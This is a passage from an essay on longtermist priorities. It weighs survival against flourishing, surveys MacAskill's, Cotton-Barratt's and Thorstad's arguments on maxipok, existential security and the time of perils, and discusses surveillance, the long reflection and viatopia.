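Making survival certain adds 0.02, while perfect flourishing adds 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing every threat to survival. The ratio grows quickly as survival becomes more likely and flourishing falls. It is 361 when the chance of survival is 0.95 and flourishing is 0.05, and nearly 10,000 when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

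Nobody can solve either problem completely, so comparing small improvements is more relevant. On the original figures, one extra percentage point of flourishing is worth eight times as much as one extra point of survival. But if the same money could buy either a whole point of survival or a tenth of a point of flourishing, survival would be the better purchase. MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest argument against his position. He claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

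He also points out that a world that needed saving is probably worse run than one that was never in danger. If the 20% of worlds that would otherwise be lost had a flourishing score of only 0.05, making survival certain would raise the total to 0.09 rather than 0.10.

The large ratios depend on where the line between surviving and flourishing falls. A flourishing score of 0.1 could mean that every surviving future is worth 10 out of 100, or that one in ten is worth 100 and the other nine are worthless. If those nine lost nearly all their value because of events this century, they wouldn't count as surviving under MacAskill's definition. The surviving score would then fall from 0.8 to 0.08, and the flourishing score would rise to 1. The expected value would still be 0.08, but it could be raised only by improving the chance of surviving. The case for a separate project of improving flourishing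 therefore depends on many surviving futures being mediocre or going wrong only after this century.

### Why a near-best future may be a narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that flourishing is low because only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *near-best future*, or *eutopia*, has at least 90% of that future's value, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 50%.

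Moorhouse and MacAskill define a future's percentage value by gambles. A future is worth less than 50% if an even chance of eutopia or extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. This makes their thesis demanding. They ask us to imagine a *common-sense utopia*, in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, war has ended and nature has recovered. To deny that this future is mostly great, we have to think a coin toss between eutopia and extinction would be better. They accept that this isn't intuitively obvious, and add that hoping for such a gamble is different from being entitled to take it on everyone's behalf.

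Moorhouse and MacAskill begin their case by noting that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty. Often even the victims didn't see that this was wrong. Today, people with very different moral views agree that the world is deeply flawed but disagree about how. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare over the past few centuries.

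Greater wealth might remove many of these wrongs, so the more important test is whether common-sense utopia could contain a serious flaw that its inhabitants wouldn't notice. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest several:

- The population could be the wrong size. If value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, a civilisation that stays in one solar system could have less than a billionth of the value of one that fills a galaxy. On views that count only wellbeing above some minimum level, a huge population of short-lived beings might be worse than nothing.
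- People could treat digital minds badly by owning them as software. But if digital minds got the vote, they might soon outnumber humans and control society, which would lose almost everything of value if there is something distinctively important about human values.
- People could misunderstand wellbeing. Health and money help nearly everyone now, whichever theory of wellbeing is correct. An advanced civilisation could instead design beings for constant bliss, or for knowledge and friendship, and a life that is ideal on one theory may be nearly worthless on another.
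- The first people to reach other star systems could divide them in a way that wastes most of them.

Their list also includes the balance between happiness and suffering, the value of diversity, and several stranger questions. Many of these have no answer that is acceptable on every reasonable moral view.

A single mistake could remove so much of a future's value because, on this view, value is a product of several factors. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, a future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of five independent factors, with every score equally likely, and its value is the five scores multiplied together. The average score on each factor is 0.5, but the average value is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. A future with four perfect scores and one of 0.1 is worth only 0.1. By their definition, the best feasible future in this model is worth about 0.64, and only about 6 futures in 1,000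 are worth at least half that.

Multiplying the factors makes the target narrow only if very low scores are common. If every factor scored between 0.8 and 1, the average value would be 0.9^5, or about 0.59, and most futures would be mostly great. The scores might also rise and fall together, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well may be wise about space too. The history of moral mistakes gives some support to the pessimistic version, but we can't infer from it how many factors there are or how badly a rich and well-informed society would do on them.

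Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest a psychological reason why eutopia looks closer than it is. People tend to think that one more thing would make their lives nearly perfect, then get used to it once they have it. We may see common-sense utopia the same way, while its inhabitants might see plenty of room for improvement.

In their most systematic argument, they survey the ways value could depend on what a civilisation produces. They call a moral view *fussy* if, on that view, mostly-great futures would be very unlikely unless people deliberately aimed at the best, and *easygoing* if such futures would be common.

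| How value adds up | What a mostly-great future requires |
|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Humanity must use most of some 20 billion reachable galaxies, and use them in almost exactly the best way |
| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | The universe is probably so large that humanity can change its value only slightly, and over small changes a curve is almost a straight line, so the requirements are the same as above |
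| The difference humanity makes has a low upper limit, and good and bad things count separately | The future must contain almost nothing bad. One bad star system among 10^22 is enough to spoil it |
| The difference humanity makes has a low upper limit, and bad things are subtracted from good ones first | Many futures qualify |

Only the last row is easygoing, and it has an odd consequence. A future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, would be worth no more than extinction, but adding a single star system of common-sense utopia would make it near-best.

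Someone unsure which row is right could average over them. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, two views on which value has an upper limit put common-sense utopia at 0.8, and an unlimited view puts it at 0.0001. With equal confidence in each view, the average is about 0.53, which would make common-sense utopia mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this way of averaging because it assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, that discovery should have cut the weight of the unlimited view by a factor of a billion, which seems absurd. The unlimited view has more influence on the methods they prefer.

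That is a fair objection to one method, but they admit that comparisons between moral theories are very difficult. Someone still confident that common-sense utopia is mostly great could take the oddities of the last row as a reason to look for a better easygoing theory. The survey also leaves out views on which some futures can't be compared in value.

### Reaching a narrow target anyway

A narrow target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers design them. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether future people would aim at a near-best future.

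They doubt that most people will come to agree on what is best and also want to promote it. People now agree largely on the value of things like health and wealth, which help with almost any goal, and this agreement may break down once everyone has plenty of them. Past moral progress often happened because oppressed groups spoke up for themselves, which chickens can't do and digital minds might be designed not to do. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes, but people may not want advice that would change their basic values.

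Great wealth could make people more altruistic, since someone who owned a galaxy might run out of selfish uses for it. But some selfish desires, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to own more than a rival, may have no limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

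Their central argument against widespread agreement covers both main positions in metaethics. If there are objective moral truths, they will probably strike most people as strange. People could learn them and not care, or avoid learning them if moral beliefs automatically changed what they wanted. If there are no objective truths, people who start from different places have little reason to end up with exactly the same values. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which possible experiences are best and what sort of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. The argument works only if the target is narrow, because otherwise rough agreement would be enough.

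They are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a small minority wants to maximise total wellbeing. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. So a good outcome might only require that a minority has the right values and can bargain with everyone else.

Trade would help much less if the other groups also wanted as many galaxies as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in 1,000 has the relevant altruistic values, they might be about one in 100 of the people whose desires grow in proportion to resources. If each group got a share that matched its numbers and nobody gained by trading, the altruists would get about 1% of the galaxies. Threats are another problem, because someone who didn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them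 unless an animal lover handed over resources, and carrying out the threat would make the world worse. An early lock-in could also make a near-best future impossible before any bargaining took place.

MacAskill used to think the expected value of a surviving future was less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments like these raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after more analysis he lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. These estimates are personal judgements, but they are why he thinks a narrow target is compatible with some optimism.

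### Whether futures fall into two groups

Maxipok would be a good rule if mediocre futures were very unlikely. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into "very good ones and very bad ones", and less useful if they vary continuously. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi call the strong version of this assumption *Dichotomy*. It holds that the difference humanity and its successors make to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do can produce an outcome in between.

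To show what goes wrong without Dichotomy, they imagine that small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0, but its lasting authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Losing 5% isn't a catastrophe, so anyone following maxipok would choose the government despite its lower expected value.

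MacAskill and Assadi separate an action's effect on the chance of catastrophe from its effect on how good a surviving future is. If *P* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, *K* is the expected value of the future if we do, and a catastrophe is worth 0, the total effect of an action is

(*P*_after − *P*_before) × *K*_before + *P*_after × (*K*_after − *K*_before).

For the world government, this is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (−5) = −4. They call the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact. Under Dichotomy the second term would always be small, because a surviving future would be worth about the same whatever we did. The best action overall would then also be close to the best at preventing catastrophe.

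MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to believe Dichotomy. One is that surviving societies might all improve until they are near-best. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track", which MacAskill and Assadi take to mean that a society good enough to reach 1% of the possible value would go on to reach perhaps 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity capturing an object that comes close enough.

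Their counterexample is an immortal dictator with complete power, who might discover what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out. The value of the future could then be almost anything, depending on what the dictator wanted. Dichotomy would also hold if cultural evolution pushed every surviving society towards the same form, even an imperfect one. But they think people who understood such pressures could probably coordinate to resist them.

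Another possible reason is that value has an upper limit low enough for most surviving societies to get close to it. MacAskill and Assadi think the limit would have to lie in a fairly narrow range. If it were too high, most futures would fall far short, and if it were too low, we might already be near it and have little to gain from a long future.

They also doubt that badness has a matching lower limit. Suppose the solar system is going to fill with beings in excruciating pain, and somebody can build a machine that will either end civilisation painlessly or create ten times as many victims. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, building the machine makes sense only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. Few people would think the extra victims make almost no difference. If badness has no limit, some bad futures can be enormously worse than others, which contradicts Dichotomy.

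The view could imply that survival is bad in expectation. If one solar system of happy people is close to the upper limit of value, and the worst future fills 10^22 star systems with suffering, a chance of that future greater than about one in 10^22 would outweigh everything good. Someone who accepted this would have a reason to promote extinction, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

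The remaining reason is that the best use of resources might be vastly better than almost any other likely use. In that case, a civilisation's future would be worth almost nothing by comparison unless it found the best use and filled the universe with it. In MacAskill and Assadi's precise version of this claim, other likely uses with positive value average less than a thousandth of the value of the best ones.

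The best possible future should be compared with the futures people are likely to make, not with every possible arrangement of matter. Almost all of those arrangements are worthless, but most arrangements of steel and rubber aren't cars, and car factories still make cars. The evidence on how much better the best future would be is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. On the other hand, perception usually grows much more slowly than the stimulus that causes it. And few people would trade ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for three days of the best possible experience followed by ten neutral years, though they should if that experience were more than about 1,200 times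 better than those moments.

MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, partly because humans didn't evolve to feel as much joy as possible. *No Easy Eutopia* needs only the much weaker claim that few likely uses of resources are even half as good as the best. If typical uses were a tenth as good as the best, near-best futures would be a narrow target and Dichotomy would still be false.

Even if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than the rest, a future could have intermediate value because different groups could control different parts of space. If those who had found the best use controlled 30% of the resources, the future would be worth about 30. This seems to be MacAskill and Assadi's strongest argument, because it needs no particular theory of value. The argument works best when there are a few large groups. If a thousand independent groups each had a 30% chance of using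 an equal share well, the total would almost certainly be between 25 and 35, so possible futures would again fall into two clusters, one at extinction and one around 30. But anything that raised each group's chance to 40% would move the upper cluster to around 40, and Dichotomy rules out such a shift.

They add that anyone unsure about all this should average over the possibilities, and that averaging a distribution that has two peaks with one that doesn't usually gives a result that isn't sharply divided. The result would still be sharply divided if far more were at stake when Dichotomy is true, but they think arguments of that kind give too much weight to whichever theory has the most extreme possible rewards.

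Someone could also defend maxipok by claiming that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this century could bring other kinds of lock-in. They also note that if the effects of everything short of extinction faded away, the right aim would be the survival of any civilisation descended from ours. AI systems that killed everyone could be such a civilisation, so this aim would give no reason to work on AI alignment, which many supporters of maxipok consider the top priority.

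### A weaker dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, put the argument more briefly for readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. In one reply, Cotton-Barratt (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*) objected that maxipok is a heuristic, so it can't be true or false and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might adopt. Cotton-Barratt also thought that by attacking a particularly strong form of maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi had attributed to its defenders an implausibly strong form of Dichotomy, which Bostrom probably never held.

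Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker claim more plausible: most lock-ins that predictably affect the value of the future and move us away from the best outcomes leave us with worlds less than 10% as good as we would otherwise have had. That would make them existential catastrophes in their own right. Cotton-Barratt accepts that there are exceptions, such as dividing the universe equally between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

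Suppose a future without lock-in is worth 100, and there are ten equally likely harmful lock-ins. Eight are severe and would leave the future worth 5, while two are mediocre and would leave it worth 40. The severe ones account for 760 of the 880 points that could be lost, or about 86%, so someone who followed maxipok with a 90% threshold would be addressing most of the expected loss. But preventing a mediocre lock-in would still save 60 points, compared with 95 for a severe one. If the mediocre one were twice as easy to prevent, it would be the better target. The weaker dichotomy therefore supports maxipok as a default, but it gives no reason to ignore a mediocre lock-in that someone has a good chance of preventing.

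The case of the strong world government still counts against maxipok too, since one exception is enough to show that maxipok can recommend the worse option. Cotton-Barratt could accept this and say that every heuristic has exceptions. MacAskill and Assadi would then need to show that people would do better with a different rule. They propose working on *grand challenges*, meaning events whose surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Cotton-Barratt objects that they don't argue that pursuing their suggestions would do more good in expectation than following maxipok.

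That criticism seems right. Identifying a change of 0.1% in the value of the whole future takes a lot of judgement, and people could easily persuade themselves that their favourite cause qualified. Maxipok is also easier for rivals to agree on, because governments with opposite ideas of a good society can still cooperate to prevent extinction. It loses some of this advantage if flawed but surviving futures count as catastrophes, since governments would then have to agree on which futures are flawed.

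The dispute matters less for MacAskill and Assadi's practical recommendations than for their criticism of maxipok. They want people to work on the rights of digital beings, the allocation of space and the institutions that will govern advanced AI. If most mistakes in these areas would destroy over 90% of the future's value, this work *is* existential risk reduction, and someone following maxipok should already be doing it. The weaker dichotomy therefore supports much of this work but undermines the claim that it goes beyond existential risk. It also doesn't support following maxipok by working only on extinction.

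No one yet knows how often harmful lock-ins are that severe. Cotton-Barratt offers the claim as an intuition. The thousandfold gap between the best and typical uses of resources would support it if real, but even a tenfold gap would leave many cases close to the 10% line. Lock-ins that divide resources between groups could fall anywhere above or below that line.

The weaker dichotomy also leaves out actions that would make the future better than we should otherwise expect. If MacAskill is right that a surviving future is worth only about 10 in expectation, we could gain a great deal without preventing any further loss. Even the mediocre society worth 40 would then be four times as good as the expected surviving future.

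## Existential security and the states that would follow it

On the most demanding reading, an existential win is a state that is both secure and flourishing. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity work toward this in three phases: reach existential security, then take a long time to work out which future would be best (the Long Reflection), and only then bring that future about (achieving our potential).

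*What is existential security*, a commentary on this part of Ord's book, quotes his description of existential security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". To get there, humanity has to *preserve* its potential by dealing with immediate dangers and *protect* it through lasting changes to norms and institutions. Ord compares the first to fighting the latest fire and the second to making sure fire never poses a serious threat again. He doesn't think anyone has to foresee every danger now, provided later generations take new risks seriously as soon as they appear.

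### What security leaves undone

*What is existential security* defines existential security as a state in which existential risk is low and humanity's potential is still intact. The second condition is needed because risk can also be low after a catastrophe. An empty planet has no existential risk, because nobody is left whose potential could be lost, and a dictatorship that has already ruined the future and can never fall is in much the same position.

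Existential security keeps good futures possible but doesn't bring them about. A secure civilisation could settle for a pleasant mediocrity, or debate for ever without acting. How much this matters depends on how likely such outcomes are. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, quotes one writer who expects that humanity, given enough time with its potential intact, has "a very high chance of fulfilling it". If so, reaching security is worth nearly as much as reaching the final goal. By contrast, MacAskill's estimate that a surviving future has only 5% to 10% of the value it could have suggests that most of the work would remain after security was reached.

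Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A permanent choice that wasted nearly all of the future would be an existential catastrophe, so a civilisation likely to make one isn't secure. MacAskill counts only catastrophes this century as failures to survive, so later ones lower his estimate. A secure civilisation could still make smaller permanent mistakes, or fail to get round to anything better.

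Bostrom's technological maturity is another possible milestone, but it measures a civilisation's capabilities rather than its safety. A mature civilisation might still consist of hostile powers that could each destroy the others, while a cautious civilisation could become secure with technology that was far from mature. Bostrom classes never reaching maturity as permanent stagnation, so maturity is necessary for a good outcome in his scheme. It is not sufficient, because a civilisation that has reached maturity can still undergo flawed realisation or subsequent ruination.

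Technological maturity could make existential security easier to keep. Ord suggests that the number of possible dangerous inventions may be limited, so a civilisation that had reached maturity would face no new ones, though it would first have to survive making them.

### How fast the risk has to fall

Let r(t) be the risk of existential catastrophe in century t, if humanity gets that far. Humanity's chance of lasting forever is the product of (1 − r(t)) over all centuries. If no century is certain to bring catastrophe, this product is above zero only if the risks add up to a finite number.

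For any risk r, 1 − r is at most e^(−r), so the chance of surviving a series of risks is at most e raised to minus their sum. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of survival falls to zero. If the sum is finite, then from some century onwards the remaining risks add up to less than 1. The chance that at least one of them occurs can't exceed their sum, so there is still some chance of avoiding them all.

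Here are three paths. Two start from Ord's estimate of one in six for the coming century.

| Risk in each century | Survives 10 centuries | Survives 100 | Survives 1,000 | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 every time | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1/6, then half as much each century | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1/6, 1/7, 1/8 and so on | 33% | 5% | 0.5% | 0 |

In the bottom row, the risk falls every century and approaches zero. But the chance of surviving n centuries is 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 and so on, which simplifies to 5/(n + 5) and also approaches zero. The sum of the risks grows slowly but without limit, whereas on the halving path it is one third.

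The halving path also shows when a civilisation becomes secure. At the start, its total risk across all future centuries is about 30%, which is too high to count as secure. Five centuries later, the total remaining risk is about 1%. On the other two paths, the total remaining risk is always 100%, so the civilisation never becomes secure, even though the risk in any one century eventually becomes tiny.

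In Ord's own, gentler example, the risk is 1% this century and falls by a tenth each century after that, so the risks sum to 10% and humanity has about a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If the risk stayed at 1%, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only a twentieth of the time it has already survived. Ord describes the total as a risk budget that all generations have to share.

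Because no civilisation can last for ever, existential security does not require risk to keep falling indefinitely. *What is existential security* considers a future that ends after a trillion years, when the last stars die. A constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year would then add up to only about 1%. It also notes that the risk can sometimes rise, as long as the trend is downwards. The total risk over the whole future is therefore a better test of security than whether the risk falls every century.

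### Thorstad's challenge

It is natural to think that the more danger humanity is in, the more important it is to reduce the danger. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that on many assumptions the opposite is true. He starts from a simple model in which each century humanity survives is worth the same amount v, each century has the same risk r, and every catastrophe is extinction. The expected value of the future is then

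v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Removing all of this century's risk while leaving later risks unchanged gains exactly v, whatever r is, because humanity gets this century for certain and then faces the same prospects it faces today. Eliminating 10% of this century's risk is worth a tenth of v, whether that takes the risk from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. A cut of one percentage point is worth less when the starting risk is higher. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v.

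A century of human existence is worth a great deal, but a project that cut this century's existential risk by one trillionth would be worth a trillionth of that. Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

He then tries more generous assumptions. Suppose the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5v if the risk is 20% per century, but about 50,000v if it is 0.2%, so growth raises the value of the cut far more for optimists about risk than for pessimists. If every century instead has the same value, cutting the risk in *every* century by 10% is worth only five ninths of v when the risk starts at 20%. Even a 90% cut in every century leaves a 2% risk per century and adds 45v.

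Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, traces some inflated estimates to a focus on cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period. A modest-sounding claim about the whole future can require very low risk in each century. For example, a civilisation with a constant risk has to keep it at about 1.4 in a million per century to have even a one in a million chance of lasting a billion years.

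The assumption that can rescue the high stakes is what Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls the *time of perils*. Risk is high for N centuries and then, if humanity gets through them, drops to a much lower level for good. Nearly all the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f now comes from the term

f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × (value of the safe future).

The table gives the value of a 10% cut when the risk during the perils is 20% per century. The first three rows are Thorstad's, and the last applies his formula to the risk that gives an even chance of lasting a billion years.

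| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 27v | 0.1v |
| 7 in 100 million | 230,000v | 38,000v | 5v |

So the danger has to be brief and the period after it extremely safe. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. The first person should do a lot to stay alive, because they probably have a long life ahead. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

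The challenge weakens the case for preserving humanity's potential more than the case for protecting it. In this model, ending the perils one century sooner is worth almost as much as eliminating all of this century's risk (the difference is a single v). Someone persuaded by Thorstad's argument could still think it very important to reach security if they knew of a way to bring it closer.

### Replies to the challenge

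The stakes can be high even if the time of perils is unlikely. If it has a 1% chance of being true in its most favourable form, the 10% cut above is still worth about 2,300v. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years.

The same reply points out that when we are unsure how high the yearly risk is, optimistic possibilities count for more in the average because they contain most of the expected future. Suppose the yearly risk is constant and equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%. Humanity then has an expected 1,000 years left in the first case and 10,000 in the second, which averages to 5,500. A constant risk of about 0.018% gives the same figure, and this is much closer to the lower estimate than to the midpoint of 0.055%.

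Bernard gives a reason to keep the probability low. He breaks one version of the argument, in which advanced AI that shares human goals ends the period of danger, into 18 premises. These include claims about AI, future risks, the value of future lives and morality itself. If each premise had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be 0.00038%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%.

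But if each premise is 90% likely, the probability that all of them hold is 15%, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on how cautious one is about each step. The premises also aren't independent, since an AI able to deal with pandemics is probably better at stopping hostile AI too. Bernard acknowledges this and offers the figures only as an illustration. His other point holds up better: someone who finds the argument improbable has to decide whether to stake everything on a small chance of an enormous benefit. A sceptic can add that high-stakes possibilities are easy to invent, and that none deserves a substantial probability without positive evidence.

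Defenders can reply that the danger is the surprising part of the hypothesis, not the safety. Humanity faced only small natural risks for most of its existence, and pessimists already accept that the present century is unusual, so a return to low risk is less surprising than it seems. This is a fair argument against dismissing the hypothesis, but humanity was safer in the past because it lacked the means to destroy itself, and it won't lose those means now.

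*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues instead that advanced technology might create an enormous amount of welfare in a short time, so the future could be immensely valuable even if humanity never becomes safe. In the simple model, if every century after this one were worth a million times as much, removing all of this century's risk would be worth about 800,000v, even with a 20% risk in each later century. If the jump in value were 50 centuries away, the gain would be only about 15v. The reply therefore depends on abundance coming soon, much as the time of perils argument depends on safety coming soon.

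### What could produce security

Sagan and Ord both think the problem is that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad finds this short on detail and tries to estimate how much unity could change. Two countries already have more than 15% of the world's population each. Even for a country with only 5%, uniting everyone would multiply the number of people its government cares about by twenty, and he thinks ending the time of perils would take a much larger change. Voters may also reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

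Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more exact economic argument, using a model in which society divides its labour between producing consumption goods and producing safety. Risk is proportional to C^ε × H^(−β), where C is consumption, H is the output of the safety sector, and ε and β are how strongly each affects the risk. If both exponents are 1 and both outputs double, the risk doesn't change, so safety has to grow faster than consumption for the risk to fall. Aschenbrenner argues that it would if society spent its resources optimally, because as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The risk would rise for a while and then fall exponentially towards zero, fast enough for the sum of the risk over all time to be finite.

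Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts that consumption drives the risk. Engineered pandemics and hostile AI come from new technology, and safety research can also be dangerous. A system that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it, and Ord thinks researching such systems would be a mistake. There is also little reason to expect optimal spending on safety, because safety benefits everyone and each country would prefer the others to pay for it.

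Sagan also thought that surviving civilisations have to settle space. If ten settlements each had an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be 1 in 10^20. But if there was also a 0.1% chance of a single disaster destroying them all, the total risk would be about 0.1%, the same as on the constant path in the first table.

Thorstad thinks the main dangers are ones that settlements would share. Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, and it is hard to see why a pathogen or an AI able to kill everyone on Earth would spare Mars. Distances of many light years could protect settlements from one another, but settlements that far apart are millennia away. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, disputes Thorstad's treatment of settlement but agrees that dealing with one risk after another won't be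 enough and that humanity needs "a real game-changer".

Many current defenders of the time of perils rely on AI to bring existential security, but Thorstad sets it aside as too complicated for his paper. According to Bernard, an AI that shared human goals would have to be able to handle every other existential risk, block any hostile AI, keep its goals indefinitely and be kept from people who would misuse it. Some dangers might be beyond its abilities, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. The institutions described in *AGI and Lock-in* would meet several of these requirements, but they could equally well preserve a tyranny.

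### Security through surveillance or a world government

If a small group could kill everyone with equipment that anybody can buy, preventing this might require watching everybody. Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* holds that some technologies would destroy civilisation by default once someone discovered them, and he considers stronger global government as a response. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall. Bernard asks which freedoms people would have to give up for the protection of a dominant AI, and at what point they would be giving up too much.

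A permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe, so r(t) has to include its probability. A world authority that reduces this century's other existential risks from 10% to 1% makes humanity safer only if its own chance of becoming a permanent tyranny is below about 9%. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance in each later century that someone takes it over and makes it a permanent tyranny, humanity is back on the constant-risk path and has no chance of avoiding existential catastrophe forever.

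This doesn't show that every central authority is a mistake, since an authority might have power only over a short list of dangerous materials, or lose its powers unless separate bodies keep renewing them. But people who propose surveillance as a route to security need to estimate how likely the system is to go wrong over a much longer period than any government has lasted.

### The long reflection

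*For A Deep Reflection* quotes Ord as writing that once humanity is secure, it will be "free to contemplate the range of futures that lie open before us". It would do so before making any irreversible decision, such as how to settle other galaxies. In *Quotes about the long reflection*, MichaelA (2020) collected early statements of the idea, many of them from interviews with MacAskill. In one, MacAskill imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years working out what is valuable. In another, he suggests perhaps a million years. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is equivalent to about seven hours in an 80-year life.

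Delay shrinks our potential, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion each year. Reflecting for 10,000 years would therefore lose two millionths of our potential, and reflecting for a million years would lose 0.02%. These losses are small enough to accept for the sake of avoiding a serious moral mistake.

If humanity isn't yet secure, the danger of waiting is much larger than the loss of galaxies. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, humanity would have about a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe during a reflection of 10,000 years, and would almost certainly suffer one in a million years. To keep the total risk at 1% over a million years, the risk per century must be 1 in a million. This is a strong reason for Ord's order of phases.

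MacAskill wants participants to lock in as little as possible and to begin with improvements that seem good on almost any moral view, such as more knowledge, empathy and time. AI systems could supply arguments and perhaps new kinds of moral experience. He thinks telling these systems to find out what is right and then do it would be reckless, and he would leave the judgement to people, at least at first. The result might be a compromise in which some parts of civilisation pursue art and ordinary flourishing and others pursue pure bliss.

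Some groups would probably not wait, because the first to settle other star systems might keep them indefinitely, which gives every group a reason to leave early. If there were a 1% chance per century that some group broke the agreement to wait and got away, the agreement would have a 37% chance of holding for 10,000 years. Enforcing it would take something close to a world authority, with all the dangers just described.

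The reflection might not have to be so long if advanced AI can do centuries of philosophy in a few weeks. Its length would then depend on how much time people need to understand and test the results. But building an AI that shares human goals may already require answers to some of the questions the reflection was supposed to settle. In response, MacAskill proposes building systems that can run an economy safely without anyone having decided what is ultimately right. That would help only if the systems' early decisions didn't close off too many options.

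Nobody has worked out who would govern the reflection. Somebody has to decide who takes part, whether newly created minds count equally, and when it is over. A group that could decide all this alone would have a good chance of choosing the result. MacAskill admits that the structure needs much more work. As an alternative, he mentions giving each of ten billion people a share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. He thinks this could go fairly well, but worries that many owners might miss the correct moral view, if there is one.

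He hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on that view. If they didn't, he would be more doubtful that there is a correct answer. Convergence would be only weak evidence that one exists if everyone had learned from the same AI advisers or grown up in the same culture. Reflection that ended in disagreement could still be worthwhile, since people can abandon factual mistakes and find compromises without agreeing on everything.

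Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, objects to using the long reflection as a reason to prevent extinction first and leave the moral questions to our descendants. Supporters of this approach argue that if our descendants conclude that preventing suffering matters most, they can decide not to settle space. Gloor replies that careful and compassionate people are the least likely to create terrible futures, so most of the expected suffering comes from futures in which such people never gain control, and ensuring that somebody survives does little to prevent those. He still thinks that keeping options open has some value. His objection applies more strongly to work that only prevents extinction than to work that makes a real reflection more likely.

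### Viatopia

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill, generalises the idea. A *viatopia* is a halfway stage at which society is already "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. The long reflection is one proposed form of viatopia. MacAskill compares a society aiming for viatopia to lost travellers who don't know their destination but can see that climbing to higher ground would help.

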